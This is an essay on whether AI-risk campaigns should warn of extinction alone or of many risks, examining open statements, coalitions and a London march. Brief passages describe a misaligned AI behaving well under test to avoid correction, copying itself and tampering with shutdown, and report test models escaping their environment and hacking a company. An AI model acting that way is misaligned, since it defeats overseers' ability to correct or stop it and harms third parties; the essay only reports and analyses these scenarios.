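# Should AI risk campaigns speak of extinction alone or of many risks at once?

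## The two strategies and what each is meant to achieve

Some researchers and campaigners believe that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone. They have been warning the public and governments since 2023, but they disagree about how to present the danger. Some want to speak only of extinction, hoping legislators will understand one danger well enough to accept a drastic remedy, such as a ban on the most powerful systems. Others want to speak of extinction together with lost jobs, harm to children, the use of AI to seize power and the possible suffering of AI systems, hoping to attract so many people, for so many different reasons, that governments cannot ignore them.

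Extinction risk is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. A single-risk message warns only of extinction or of humans losing control of AI. A multi-risk message presents several AI risks, in a list or in sequence. Message discipline means limiting every public communication to one chosen claim and leaving out others, even true ones.

### Five minutes with a legislator

A campaigner may get only five minutes with a member of parliament who, in Britain at least, usually knows little about AI beyond having used ChatGPT to help with a speech. García Martínez (2025) reported in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that 80–85% of parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with the technology. She works for ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

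The campaigner could spend all five minutes on extinction. García Martínez prefers to begin by quoting the 2023 statement in which AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies called for action on extinction risk, then hand over the list of names, and only then explain what worries her. She considers it clumsy to simply announce that AI might wipe out humanity, because the legislator will ask how, and the burden of proof will fall on a stranger from a pressure group. Speaking only about extinction leaves the legislator with one claim that is short enough to repeat. This matters because, as García Martínez observes, parliamentarians who cannot recall a message will be reluctant to speak on it.

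The campaigner could instead open with jobs or children and move on to extinction. A company cannot fully predict what its chatbot will tell a lonely teenager, because nobody programmed the answers, and the same is true of far stronger systems. This opening already has an audience. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Americans were souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction entered mainstream conversation. The danger is that the legislator starts talking about age checks and the campaigner never gets to extinction. García Martínez warns that her own comparisons to the safety rules for bridges or medicines can cause a mild version of this problem, with the conversation drifting to those subjects.

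A third campaigner might spend a minute on each of five risks: loss of control, engineered pandemics, a seizure of power, mass unemployment and the mistreatment of AI systems. That gives the legislator five chances to hear something she cares about. It may also produce an averaging effect, where people judge a set of items by their average strength, so a weak item lowers the whole. A legislator who finds the suffering of software absurd might trust the warning about extinction less after hearing the two together. Researchers would need to test whether people respond to AI risks this way, because intuition is a poor guide.

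### Four risks and their usual remedies

Misalignment is an AI system pursuing goals its makers did not intend. Engineers build a modern AI by running a training process that adjusts a huge network of numbers until its outputs score well, and inspecting those numbers afterwards tells them little about the system's goals. Human judges can penalise bad behaviour as long as they can recognise it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on what would follow if AI took over most scientific research, argues that this check fails once systems become more capable than their judges. A capable system with goals of its own would also have a reason to behave well during tests, because misbehaviour would get it corrected. By the time anyone noticed, it might have copied itself and tampered with the means of shutting it down. None of this requires the system to be conscious or malicious.

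Extinction requires a further step beyond loss of control. A system that seeks control has a reason to disempower anyone who could take it back. If its goals give it no reason to keep people alive, it may kill them as a threat or take the land and energy they live on. Someone can accept that AI may take control and still doubt that it would kill everyone, but surveys tend to combine the two outcomes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which just over half gave a 10% or higher chance of either extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which the question grouped together. The typical remedies are a ban on building superintelligence or a rule that developers must first show that a system is safe, as the makers of aircraft and drugs must.

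Power concentration means AI gives a few people, firms or states control over everyone else. This can happen even if the AI does exactly what its owners want. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that running Amazon takes 1.5 million. If AI can do such work, a small group would no longer have to persuade people to do it. The profile describes military systems that obey an official instead of the law, and systems with "secret loyalties", which appear to serve a government while serving whoever trained them. Its proposed remedies include auditing systems for such loyalties, giving many parties access to the best AI, and protecting whistleblowers.

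Economic disruption is job loss, falling wages and inequality caused by AI. As machines replace workers, income shifts from workers to the owners of capital, and the usual proposal is to redistribute it through taxes and benefits. This risk overlaps with the previous one. 80,000 Hours argues that a government that gets its revenue from AI companies has less reason to look after citizens whose labour it no longer needs, and that strikes are less effective when the strikers' labour isn't needed.

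AI welfare concerns the interests AI systems would have if they could suffer or flourish. There is no agreed test for machine consciousness, so companies may build vast numbers of AI systems without knowing whether they feel anything. Asking the systems may not settle the question. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that firms can profit from companions that act as if they had feelings, and also from training systems to deny having any. So far, the proposed remedies are mostly research, along with early work on laws and institutions that could deal with the rights of digital beings.

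Some of these remedies address more than one risk. An alignment audit, which checks what goals a system is pursuing, guards against an AI with its own agenda and against an executive who has planted one. A ban on superintelligence would block an AI takeover and the most extreme seizures of power by people, but a coup might not require AI that advanced, and existing systems would continue to replace workers. Redistribution would not make a misaligned system less dangerous. Spreading powerful AI widely makes a monopoly of power less likely, but developers with rivals would feel more pressure to skimp on safety than a sole developer would. 80,000 Hours acknowledges this trade-off and thinks it is unclear which effect outweighs the other. A legislator who hears about several risks and picks one remedy may therefore reduce the other risks, leave them unchanged, or make one of them worse.

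### What to say, whom to join and what to ask for

People who argue about "broad" and "narrow" campaigns usually treat three separate choices as one: what a single message contains, which groups to campaign with, and which policy to ask for. A campaigner can be narrow on one of these and broad on another.

Campaigns can pair the same extinction warning with different policy requests. In Britain, ControlAI's statement to parliamentarians opens with extinction and closes by asking for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, which someone worried mainly about cyberattacks could also support. Over 100 parliamentarians had backed it by February 2026, García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. As parliamentarians came to know the subject, she writes, ControlAI focused more on the case for prohibiting superintelligence. The warning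 stayed the same, but the request became much more demanding. In Washington, ControlAI pairs the extinction warning with a call for a global prohibition from the start. PauseAI, a protest movement, makes several requests. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, an attendee's account of its conference, mentions a treaty between the United States and China to halt work on the most advanced AI, public statements by politicians on extinction risk, and support for a bill called the AI Risk Evaluation Act.

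In a big-tent coalition, groups with different worries about AI campaign together for a shared demand. A children's charity and a group that fears extinction could both call for independent safety tests before release, and neither would have to mention the other's concern in its own leaflets. A conflationary alliance can look much the same from outside, but its members are united by a term they understand differently. For example, one member might use "AI safety" to mean that chatbots do not harm children, while another uses it to mean that no system escapes human control. This difference may cause no trouble until someone has to define the term in a bill.

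Evidence against one kind of breadth therefore does not carry over to the others. If listing five risks weakens a speech, campaigners have a reason to give a shorter speech, but little evidence about whether to share a platform with a trade union.

### Five things a message can change

People who say that a message "works" may have any of five results in mind.

| Outcome | Meaning | Typical evidence |
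|---|---|---|
| Belief | A person thinks the claim is true, or likely | Estimates of how probable extinction is |
| Worry | The claim troubles the person | Answers about how concerned they are |
| Salience | How high the issue ranks among the things a person or politician is attending to | Answers about the most important issue; time spent in debate |
| Mobilisation | People act on the issue: they sign, write, march or vote | Signatures, letters, turnout |
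| Content of law | What a law requires, and of whom | The text that a legislature passes |

A briefing can raise awareness without mobilising its audience. Halfway through one on superintelligence, a parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask for something practical, pointing out that one could go home "very aware" and still have no idea how to help. García Martínez has since tried to bring up concrete next steps earlier in the conversation.

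Action by legislators also doesn't guarantee a change in the law. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment of the same campaign, describes an amendment that would create binding powers framed around catastrophic AI risk. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it, some of them signatories of ControlAI's statement. The House of Commons had not yet considered it when the assessment appeared. People can also mobilise on an AI issue without believing that AI could cause extinction. A resident who signs a petition against a local data centre, for example, may never have thought about extinction.

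### Where the dispute came from

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. The letter angered many people who worked on AI policy, especially those who worked on the harm AI was already doing. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) set out the grievances of both sides to try to calm them.

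People in what came to be called "AI ethics" studied problems such as algorithmic discrimination, the treatment of workers and environmental damage. They complained that talk of extinction drew money and regulators' attention away from these problems. They also found the accounts of how AI would kill everyone thin, and suspected that the story suited AI companies because it made their products sound immensely powerful. People in "AI safety" replied that their critics had no sound argument for ruling out an uncontrollable AI and too often answered with ridicule. They argued that if the danger was real, working on bias alone might be futile.

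Even the labels caused offence. "Near-term" made the ethics side sound short-sighted, and using "safety" only for extinction implied that discrimination did not threaten the safety of those who suffered it. Yet *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* found a good deal of common ground, including a shared belief that technology companies seldom took their responsibilities seriously. The main real difference it found was in how likely each side thought AI was to slip out of human control. That difference explains much of the bitterness, because people who think the chance is negligible will see any time regulators spend on it as wasted.

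The ethics side claimed that attention to extinction reduces attention to other AI risks, an effect called displacement. Those who now want to speak of extinction alone fear the reverse, that talk of jobs and chatbots will draw attention away from extinction, which they consider the gravest danger.

This newer argument is largely among people who take extinction seriously. In 2025 *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argued against the idea that everything depends on solving misalignment, after which obedient superintelligence could handle the rest. It argued that some decisions cannot wait that long, because rivals may agree to share power only while none of them knows who will come out ahead. That October, in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, the philosopher William MacAskill urged the effective altruism movement to take on the whole transition to advanced AI. The movement tries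 to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members work in AI safety. Both proposals mainly concern what people should work on. An institute can study five problems while its director mentions only one to a legislator, although anyone who has spent years on power concentration is likely to find it hard to accept that the director leaves it out.

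## Public statements and marches, from one sentence in 2023 to broad coalitions in 2026

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, faced the choice between warning of extinction alone and warning of many risks. It had sorted the risks of AI into eight categories, including, according to the Los Angeles Times (2023), AI-designed chemical weapons, personalised disinformation, complete human dependence on machines and artificial minds slipping out of control. On 30 May it published a one-sentence statement, signed by several hundred people, that mentioned no danger from AI except extinction.

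### Twenty-two words

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority", along with other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The full statement is 22 words long and doesn't explain how AI might kill anyone or give a date, a probability or a policy. It mentions pandemics and nuclear war to show how seriously governments should take the danger, so this is a single-risk message about AI even though it names three threats to humanity.

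DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that the sentence followed a preamble more than twice as long. In it, the Center first acknowledged that experts, journalists, policymakers and the public were already discussing many urgent risks from AI. It said people still found it hard to voice concern about the most severe ones, and that a succinct statement might overcome this. The Center also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously. Common knowledge means that everyone knows what the others believe, and knows that the others know it too. A researcher who fears extinction but expects her colleagues to laugh will keep quiet, and her silence helps persuade equally worried colleagues to do the same. A public list of names can solve this problem because nobody has to speak first.

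Dan Hendrycks, the Center's executive director, described the problem in similar terms to the New York Times, calling the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their worries only in private. He said that even people in AI wrongly believed there were just "a handful of doomers" (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). The Center first showed the statement to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had recently left Google so that he could speak more freely. It then reached the large AI companies, where some employees signed. By publication, more than 350 people had signed, including the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, but Meta's leaders had not.

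Brevity helped to get those names. Hendrycks told Roose that he wanted to unite experts who shared a general concern about powerful AI but might disagree about the specific risks and what to do about them. Each added clause would have given somebody a reason to refuse. The Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause had met this problem two months earlier. According to PBS, leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not sign that letter and rejected the pause. In May, Altman, Hassabis and Microsoft's chief technology officer all signed the sentence. They probably already knew about the danger of extinction when the pause letter came out. The sentence contained no request, so they could sign it without changing their companies' plans, whereas a pause would have delayed work on their main product by half a year. The missing request is the difference a chief executive would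 notice first, but the two texts also differed in length, wording and organiser, so the comparison can't show how much it mattered.

Hendrycks told Roose that day that the Center had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because "it dilutes the message", a remark that campaigners for message discipline could quote. Yet he said the same day, in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), that as the world grapples with malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment, companies and governments must also confront the threat to human existence. Campaigners for breadth could quote that release, which also calls it crucial to address the harm that AI is already doing.

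The remarks conflict less than they appear to. Hendrycks was rejecting a menu of remedies. Thirty policy proposals would have divided people who agreed about the danger, and few readers would have remembered them. He did not claim that naming a second risk weakens a warning about the first, and he cited no test of either idea. The Center applied message discipline only to the words that people signed. His own press release put three other AI risks next to the extinction warning, on the day when most journalists would be reading it.

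This narrow text drew a varied set of signatories. Besides computer scientists, they include the climate writer Bill McKibben, a former president of Estonia, a former prime minister of Nepal, the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Peter Singer, a former chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the musician Grimes. The AI ethics lead at Google Photos also signed, which shows that people working on AI "ethics" and AI "safety" are not always opposed. Most of the signatories have public standing, because the Center sought names that would carry weight with a minister or an editor. The list is therefore poor evidence about what would persuade anyone else.

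### Critics and governments respond

The 2023 statement was only 22 words long, but critics still objected to its comparisons with pandemics and nuclear war. In *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism* (2023), ITIF, a Washington think tank on technology policy, argued that mutual deterrence had long kept the risk of nuclear war in check and that AI weapons would become part of the same stand-off. ITIF considered climate change a much better parallel, because fossil fuels, like AI, bring great benefits and do their damage slowly, and found it curious that the statement left climate out. The Center had mentioned the two other dangers only to give a sense of scale, yet ITIF spent several paragraphs on whether they were the right ones. A list of five AI risks would give critics more to dispute.

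Other critics thought the signatories were worried about the wrong thing. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argued that the history of technology suggests the greatest risks come from the people who control it. That is close to a warning about power concentration, which the statement, signed by the heads of three leading AI companies, didn't mention. The Los Angeles Times asked whether the statement was a marketing ploy, and Popular Science, in *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, suspected hype.

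Different wording probably would not have prevented those complaints about messengers and motives, but the complaint about omission depends much more on the wording. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues objected to the focus on a rogue superintelligence, which they feared would distract from problems such as surveillance and disinformation. Hendrycks had already answered that objection in the press release. But nobody had signed the press release, and most people who come across a 22-word sentence will not look for the accompanying documents.

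How far the statement changed governments' thinking is hard to say. Lazar and colleagues note that Downing Street had already invoked extinction risk that year, and that a White House document on AI strategy had mentioned it. Roose reports that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had met President Biden and Vice-President Harris earlier in May. So the Center's statement added weight to a subject that had already reached the top of two governments. One small change was that nobody laughed when the question of extinction came up at the White House that week. The statement has also stayed in use. García Martínez was still opening her briefings for British parliamentarians with it two years later, and pollsters have tested public agreement with its exact wording.

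### Three later texts

Campaigners have since varied which risks they name, what they ask for and who signs. The Future of Life Institute launched its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. In March 2026 a coalition around the same institute published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). That July, employees of the leading AI companies released an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

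| Text | Length | AI risks it names | What it asks for | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Statement on AI Risk*, May 2023 | 22 words | Extinction | That governments and others treat the risk as a priority | More than 350 people at launch, mostly experts and executives |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | 30 words | None in the statement; several in the preamble, with extinction last | A prohibition on superintelligence until two conditions hold | More than 700 people at launch, later over 50,000 |
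| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, March 2026 | 33 principles | Loss of control, monopoly, job loss, harm to children, addiction, loss of privacy and others; not extinction | The same prohibition, plus 32 other principles | 908 people and 313 organisations |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | 157 words | Loss of understanding or control | US support for an international effort to build the means of slowing down | 1,171 employees of AI companies, later 1,324 |

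The figures in the last column don't rank the texts by popularity, because the organisers were counting different things. Any member of the public could sign the superintelligence statement, but only staff of AI companies could sign the July letter. The lists can show who was willing to sign a given text at a given moment, but not how many people would have signed a different version in the same week. Each text also came with a different request, and the technology kept improving between texts.

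Some people signed several of the texts. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known scientists in the field, signed the first three, so they endorsed a warning about extinction alone and then a long list that never mentions it. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed the superintelligence statement and the Declaration. People from AI companies also signed more than one text. At least seven of the first twenty names on the July letter had signed the sentence in 2023, including Amodei and the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman.

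### A demand with the reasons left open

The 30-word Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. The risks appear only in the preamble, which the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, himself a signatory, reproduced in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The preamble lists economic obsolescence and disempowerment; losses of freedom, dignity and control; national security risks; and finally "even potential human extinction". In 2023 the Center's preamble had alluded to many risks, and its one-sentence statement named extinction. In 2025 the institute reused the Center's language about a succinct statement and common knowledge, but it put extinction last in the preamble's list and used the statement to demand a policy.

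The open letter attracted people the Center for AI Safety had never reached. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported that more than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities had signed at the launch, including Prince Harry and Richard Branson. The Future of Life Institute claimed more than 15,000 signatures the same day. The Center, which supports the cause, later put the figure above 50,000 and called the signers the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

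Some of the signatories gave their reasons in the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which the institute's website now dates to March 2026. Their comments show how much room the wording left for different concerns. Russell spoke about extinction, which he said the developers themselves considered a significant possibility. He also denied that the proposal was a ban "in the usual sense", describing it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained of AI that imitates people, grooms children and turns everyone into "slop junkies" to sell advertising. He said this is what the big technology companies really mean by superintelligence, though the release's own definition has nothing to do with advertising.

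So two people who signed the same sentence disagreed about what it would prohibit, and one of them doubted that it was a prohibition in the ordinary sense. This is a small conflationary alliance. The sentence's vagueness worked well for collecting signatures. Gordon-Levitt might have signed a text about extinction too, but nothing he said in the release suggests that extinction was his reason for signing this one.

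### Thirty-three principles, and no mention of extinction

A coalition of faith groups, unions, conservative media figures, progressive organisations and AI researchers wrote the Declaration at a series of workshops and gathered in New Orleans to ratify it, according to Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*. Its five headings are keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentration of power, protecting the human experience, human agency and liberty, and the accountability of AI companies. The preamble describes a "race to replace" people, first as creators, counsellors, caregivers and companions, then in most jobs and positions of authority. It also lists risks to social stability, national security, prosperity, civil liberties, privacy, democracy, childhood, family, faith and community.

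*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* never uses the word "extinction", and it uses "catastrophic harm" only once, in a principle about criminal penalties for executives. The preamble accuses an "influential fringe" of wanting to alter or replace humanity. Readers new to AI could finish the document without learning that some of its signatories think the technology might kill them.

People worried about extinction, however, have long wanted these policies. Under the first heading, the coalition asks for a prohibition on superintelligence in almost the same words as the statement of October 2025. It also wants working off-switches and independent review before anyone develops highly autonomous systems that may be hard to control. It would forbid designs that let an AI copy itself, improve itself without human involvement, control weapons of mass destruction or resist shutdown, because these abilities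 would make a misaligned system hard to stop. A government that carried out every proposal under the first heading would adopt much of ControlAI's programme, even if it had never heard ControlAI's argument for it.

But a government could also start with other principles. The prohibition on superintelligence is one of 33, and it is about as long as the rule requiring companies to label AI-generated content. A legislator could back labels, safety tests for chatbots that talk to suicidal teenagers and stronger rights over personal data, and reasonably claim to support the Declaration. The institute leads with these nearer harms. In the release, its president, Anthony Aguirre, spoke of harmed children, lost jobs and billionaires with extraordinary power. The institute had also begun an advertising campaign costing up to $8 million in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, aimed at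 people who already felt AI's impact.

The Declaration leaves out extinction, but several groups that fear extinction above all endorsed it, including ControlAI and PauseAI. So did Malo Bourgon, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group whose leaders expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon. Other endorsers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America. ControlAI talks to parliamentarians mainly about extinction, so at least one of the more disciplined campaigns treats its own message and its choice of allies as separate decisions.

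Endorsing the principles didn't commit signatories to much. On the Future of Life Institute's site, they "agree with the spirit" of the principles, which leaves them free to dislike some particulars. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, America's largest federation of trade unions, used similar wording and attached its own statement, in which it insisted that work must be central to any debate about AI and added eight policies, including stronger labour rights, wider collective bargaining and copyright protection. None of the eight concerns superintelligence. The coalition's 33 principles still didn't cover what one of its most important members cared about most. Anyone planning a multi-risk message should expect similar additions, because each item on the list shows groups with other concerns that there was room for theirs.

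The "No AI Personhood" principle may repel some people who worry about AI welfare and would otherwise be natural allies. Under it, the coalition would deny legal personhood to AI systems and forbid anyone to design a system that would deserve it. People concerned about AI welfare could accept the rule on design, since the surest way to avoid mistreating a digital mind is not to create one. The denial of personhood is much harder for them to accept, because if a company broke the rule and built a system that deserved personhood, the law would still withhold it. The coalition has settled part of the question of digital beings' rights before researchers have done much work on it. A separate principle says that AI should not claim experiences it lacks, but this is hard to apply because no one can tell which experiences those are.

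The rule need not come from indifference to suffering. An AI that counted as a legal person might take the blame for harm its makers caused, and the Declaration elsewhere forbids companies to use AI as a shield against liability. Even so, the clash means that adding issues to a campaign does not always broaden its support. A campaign that included the suffering of AI systems would have trouble recruiting people who signed this Declaration because it puts humans first. Likewise, a message broadened to attract churches and unions may put off people who worry about AI suffering.

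### A letter from inside the companies

The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, says that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. No company or country wants to slow down alone. The letter's only request is for the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing down together. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Loss of control is the only specific danger it names, so this is a single-risk message, although it never mentions extinction.

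Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the organisers deliberately did not spell out the full threat to human survival, and that this was wise because it let people sign without accepting any particular view of the danger. He would have liked the letter to be more explicit, but he believes it said about as much as it could without losing signatures. He is guessing at how potential signatories would have reacted, and he badly wanted the letter to succeed.

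The signatories' comments make the guess plausible. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote on the letter's website of a "deadly race" and of what humanity must do to survive. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes much more cautious remarks. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he thought a plan was better than panic in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped that they would not become excessive. It is hard to think of a sentence about extinction that all three would have signed. The organisers instead let each signatory add a personal comment, so Gao could describe the danger bluntly without Sawyer having to endorse his view.

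The thousand people inside the industry who signed were a small share of its workforce. Mowshowitz quotes an early tally by Andrew Trask, who used LinkedIn headcounts to estimate that about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Some of the others may have disagreed, and some may not have seen the letter on its first day. The total kept rising, and Willison (2026) gives 1,324. Senior people were much more likely to sign than these averages suggest, and the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

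The timing also helped. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that a week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked another company. On the day the letter came out, Altman said in an interview that it might be necessary to pace development. Some employees may have signed because of the hack, and others because their bosses had made it safe to sign. Nobody can tell from the list of signatories how many people would have signed the same letter a month earlier, or a blunter one that day.

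Press reports soon blurred the letter's careful wording. Mowshowitz considers the choice of "pacing" over words like "pause" or "slowdown" one of the letter's best moves. Gold's CNN headline has the employees calling for a slowdown. Her report opens by saying that they urged the US government to slow AI down so that safety measures could catch up, and gives the actual request in the next sentence. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, came closer by describing a plan for a slowdown. However carefully campaigners choose their words, journalists decide which of them to print. The Center's 22 words had a practical advantage here, because newspapers could print the whole text and often did.

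### The London march

Marching takes more effort than signing a statement, so protest organisers face a harder version of the same problem. At the end of February 2026, PauseAI held a march in London with Pull the Plug, a new British group that focuses mainly on the harm AI is already doing. Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, had set up Pull the Plug a few months earlier as a popular movement. It wants citizens' assemblies with legally binding powers to decide how AI should develop.

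Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’ A nascent AI protest coalition* put the crowd at about 300 at its peak. Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including an assembly afterwards where people discussed their fears in small groups. This was tiny for a London protest, but it was the largest AI protest that Britain had seen. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had drawn a few dozen people.

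The organisers argued that a march needs people with different concerns to draw large numbers. Lurken told Transformer that there were good points on both sides of the argument between present harms and future catastrophes, and that the sides would have to come together to make an impact. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI's international organisation, told the crowd outside Google DeepMind's headquarters that they had come with different concerns, from safety and labour to art and human dignity, and had all concluded that AI should slow down. He said listeners should take that agreement seriously. Groups that make the same demand for different reasons are harder to dismiss as a sect. But their agreement on the demand is little evidence about whether AI could cause extinction, because many of those present had come for other reasons.

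The speeches, like the crowd, were varied. PauseAI's leaders spoke about the danger to human existence, and its organising director, Irina Tavera, talked about autonomous weapons and compared the moment to the dawn of the nuclear age. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, spoke about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Outside Meta's offices, in a chant that did not mention extinction, the crowd shouted "no" each time the compère asked whether they trusted technology companies to protect their jobs, their data and their children.

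The marchers had their own priorities, and Transformer's reporter heard constantly about the environment, especially data centres and their use of water. A picture-book illustrator had spent six hours making a flag that accused AI of stealing everything, and a musician suggested licensing AI for legitimate uses only. Callum Burns-Curd, who has a master's degree in computational intelligence, was one of the few people quoted who had come mainly out of concern about extinction. He doubted that current models could do anything catastrophic, but said he "wouldn't like to promote the extinction of humanity". Few of the people the reporter asked had followed that week's biggest AI story, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, so the organisers had evidently reached people who don't usually follow AI policy.

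Before the march, Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI's British branch, wrote that the great majority of AI safety people he had met liked the idea of a big-tent protest in theory but had misgivings about actually working alongside groups that do not emphasise extinction. Another participant in the discussion doubted that most liked the idea even in theory, and said that many people, himself included, feared such alliances would backfire. Miller's impression came from conversations, and nobody had done a survey. Still, the reluctance he described is easy to understand, because people who believe that everyone may die are unlikely to want to march with groups campaigning about copyright.

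His answer was to keep the two organisations visibly separate. PauseAI had its own sign-up page and demands about slowing the development of the most powerful systems, so its message stayed on the risks of future AI. Anyone who signed up there would know what they were joining. This approach lets a group keep a narrow message within a broad event, but it probably worked better online than in the street. The diners who stopped eating to watch from a restaurant near King's Cross saw one procession, and what they learned about AI depended on which speaker or placard was in front of them.

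The broader message may not explain the larger turnout. Compared with the previous summer, PauseAI had a second organisation recruiting for it, eight more months of alarming news about AI and eight more months to build its own following. Any of these could have brought more people, and a march about extinction alone might also have grown. Some of the people who came about art or water may have gone home worried about extinction after hearing PauseAI's speakers. To find out, someone would have had to question them before and after the march, and again some months later to see whether they had acted on that worry.

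Global Action Plan, a group that supported the march, coordinated several protests against data centres around Britain the same weekend. Such protests concern AI but usually have little to do with extinction. Transformer gives no attendance figures for them, so we can't tell which cause drew the bigger crowd that weekend. Even with figures, the comparison would be hard to interpret, because the two groups of protesters had different chances of success. People who object to a data centre near their homes can usually find out which council will decide on it, and if enough of them complain, the council may refuse permission. The marchers outside DeepMind had nothing so definite to win. A larger crowd at a data centre might therefore mean that people care more about water than about survival, or only that they turn up when they think they can stop something.

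## The arguments for speaking of one risk and for speaking of many

People who argue for message discipline usually want something no government has ever done, unlike people who fight a local data centre. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI set out to convince the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. Its case for talking bluntly about extinction rests largely on how much it is asking for.

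### Drastic measures need legislators who understand why

On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, suggest making it illegal for individuals to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s, a powerful AI chip. Nine of them would cost at least $270,000, so few people would notice the limit. They would rather set it too low and hamper a few interesting projects than set it too high and risk everyone's death. They also want a ban on AI research, since AI won't always need so much computing power.

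MIRI expects the usual bargaining between legislators to turn a bill meant to keep humanity alive into an ineffective compromise. It thinks strong enough laws will pass only if policymakers "actually get it", meaning they believe that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children.

That belief is hard to convey. When Miller announced the London march in *Joseph Miller's Quick takes*, one commenter replied that audiences keep picturing a more competent chatbot instead of a system that automates science and outmanoeuvres its opponents. Even people at AI companies make this mistake. Listeners also have to grasp that the companies want AI to improve itself, that nobody has a reliable way to control such a system's goals, and that competition makes it hard for anyone to slow down alone. The commenter thought that talk of present-day harms unconnected to those points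 was mostly a distraction.

The argument has three premises: only a drastic law would prevent extinction, legislators will pass one only if they understand the danger, and other topics use up the little attention legislators have. If all three are true, campaigners should talk about extinction. The critic would have felt differently if a policy that would help a great deal were already feasible and needed only a bigger coalition.

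Many campaigners think that useful policies of this kind exist. In *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026), Miller calls an AI liability bill the most useful law that Britain could realistically pass in the short term. Even MIRI has a smaller request, which is for governments and companies to install an "off-switch", meaning the international controls and procedures they would need to halt dangerous development later. A minister could agree to that as a precaution without being convinced that AI will cause human extinction.

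The second premise also seems too strong. Legislators can vote for a drastic measure for reasons that MIRI would consider irrelevant, and *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a coalition statement, already calls for a prohibition on superintelligence for many such reasons. Understanding the danger probably matters more once the law exists. A government that had banned superintelligence to protect jobs might exempt a company that promised to retrain workers, without realising the danger of doing so.

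### When a shared word changes its meaning

People who feared uncontrollable AI used to call their subject "AI safety". Others found the name useful too, and it came to cover chatbots that give offensive answers as well as systems that might kill everyone. A minister who says she cares about AI safety may never have thought about extinction. Some people who were worried about extinction adopted the term "AI notkilleveryoneism". Others are unlikely to take up that name because it is so clumsy and specific.

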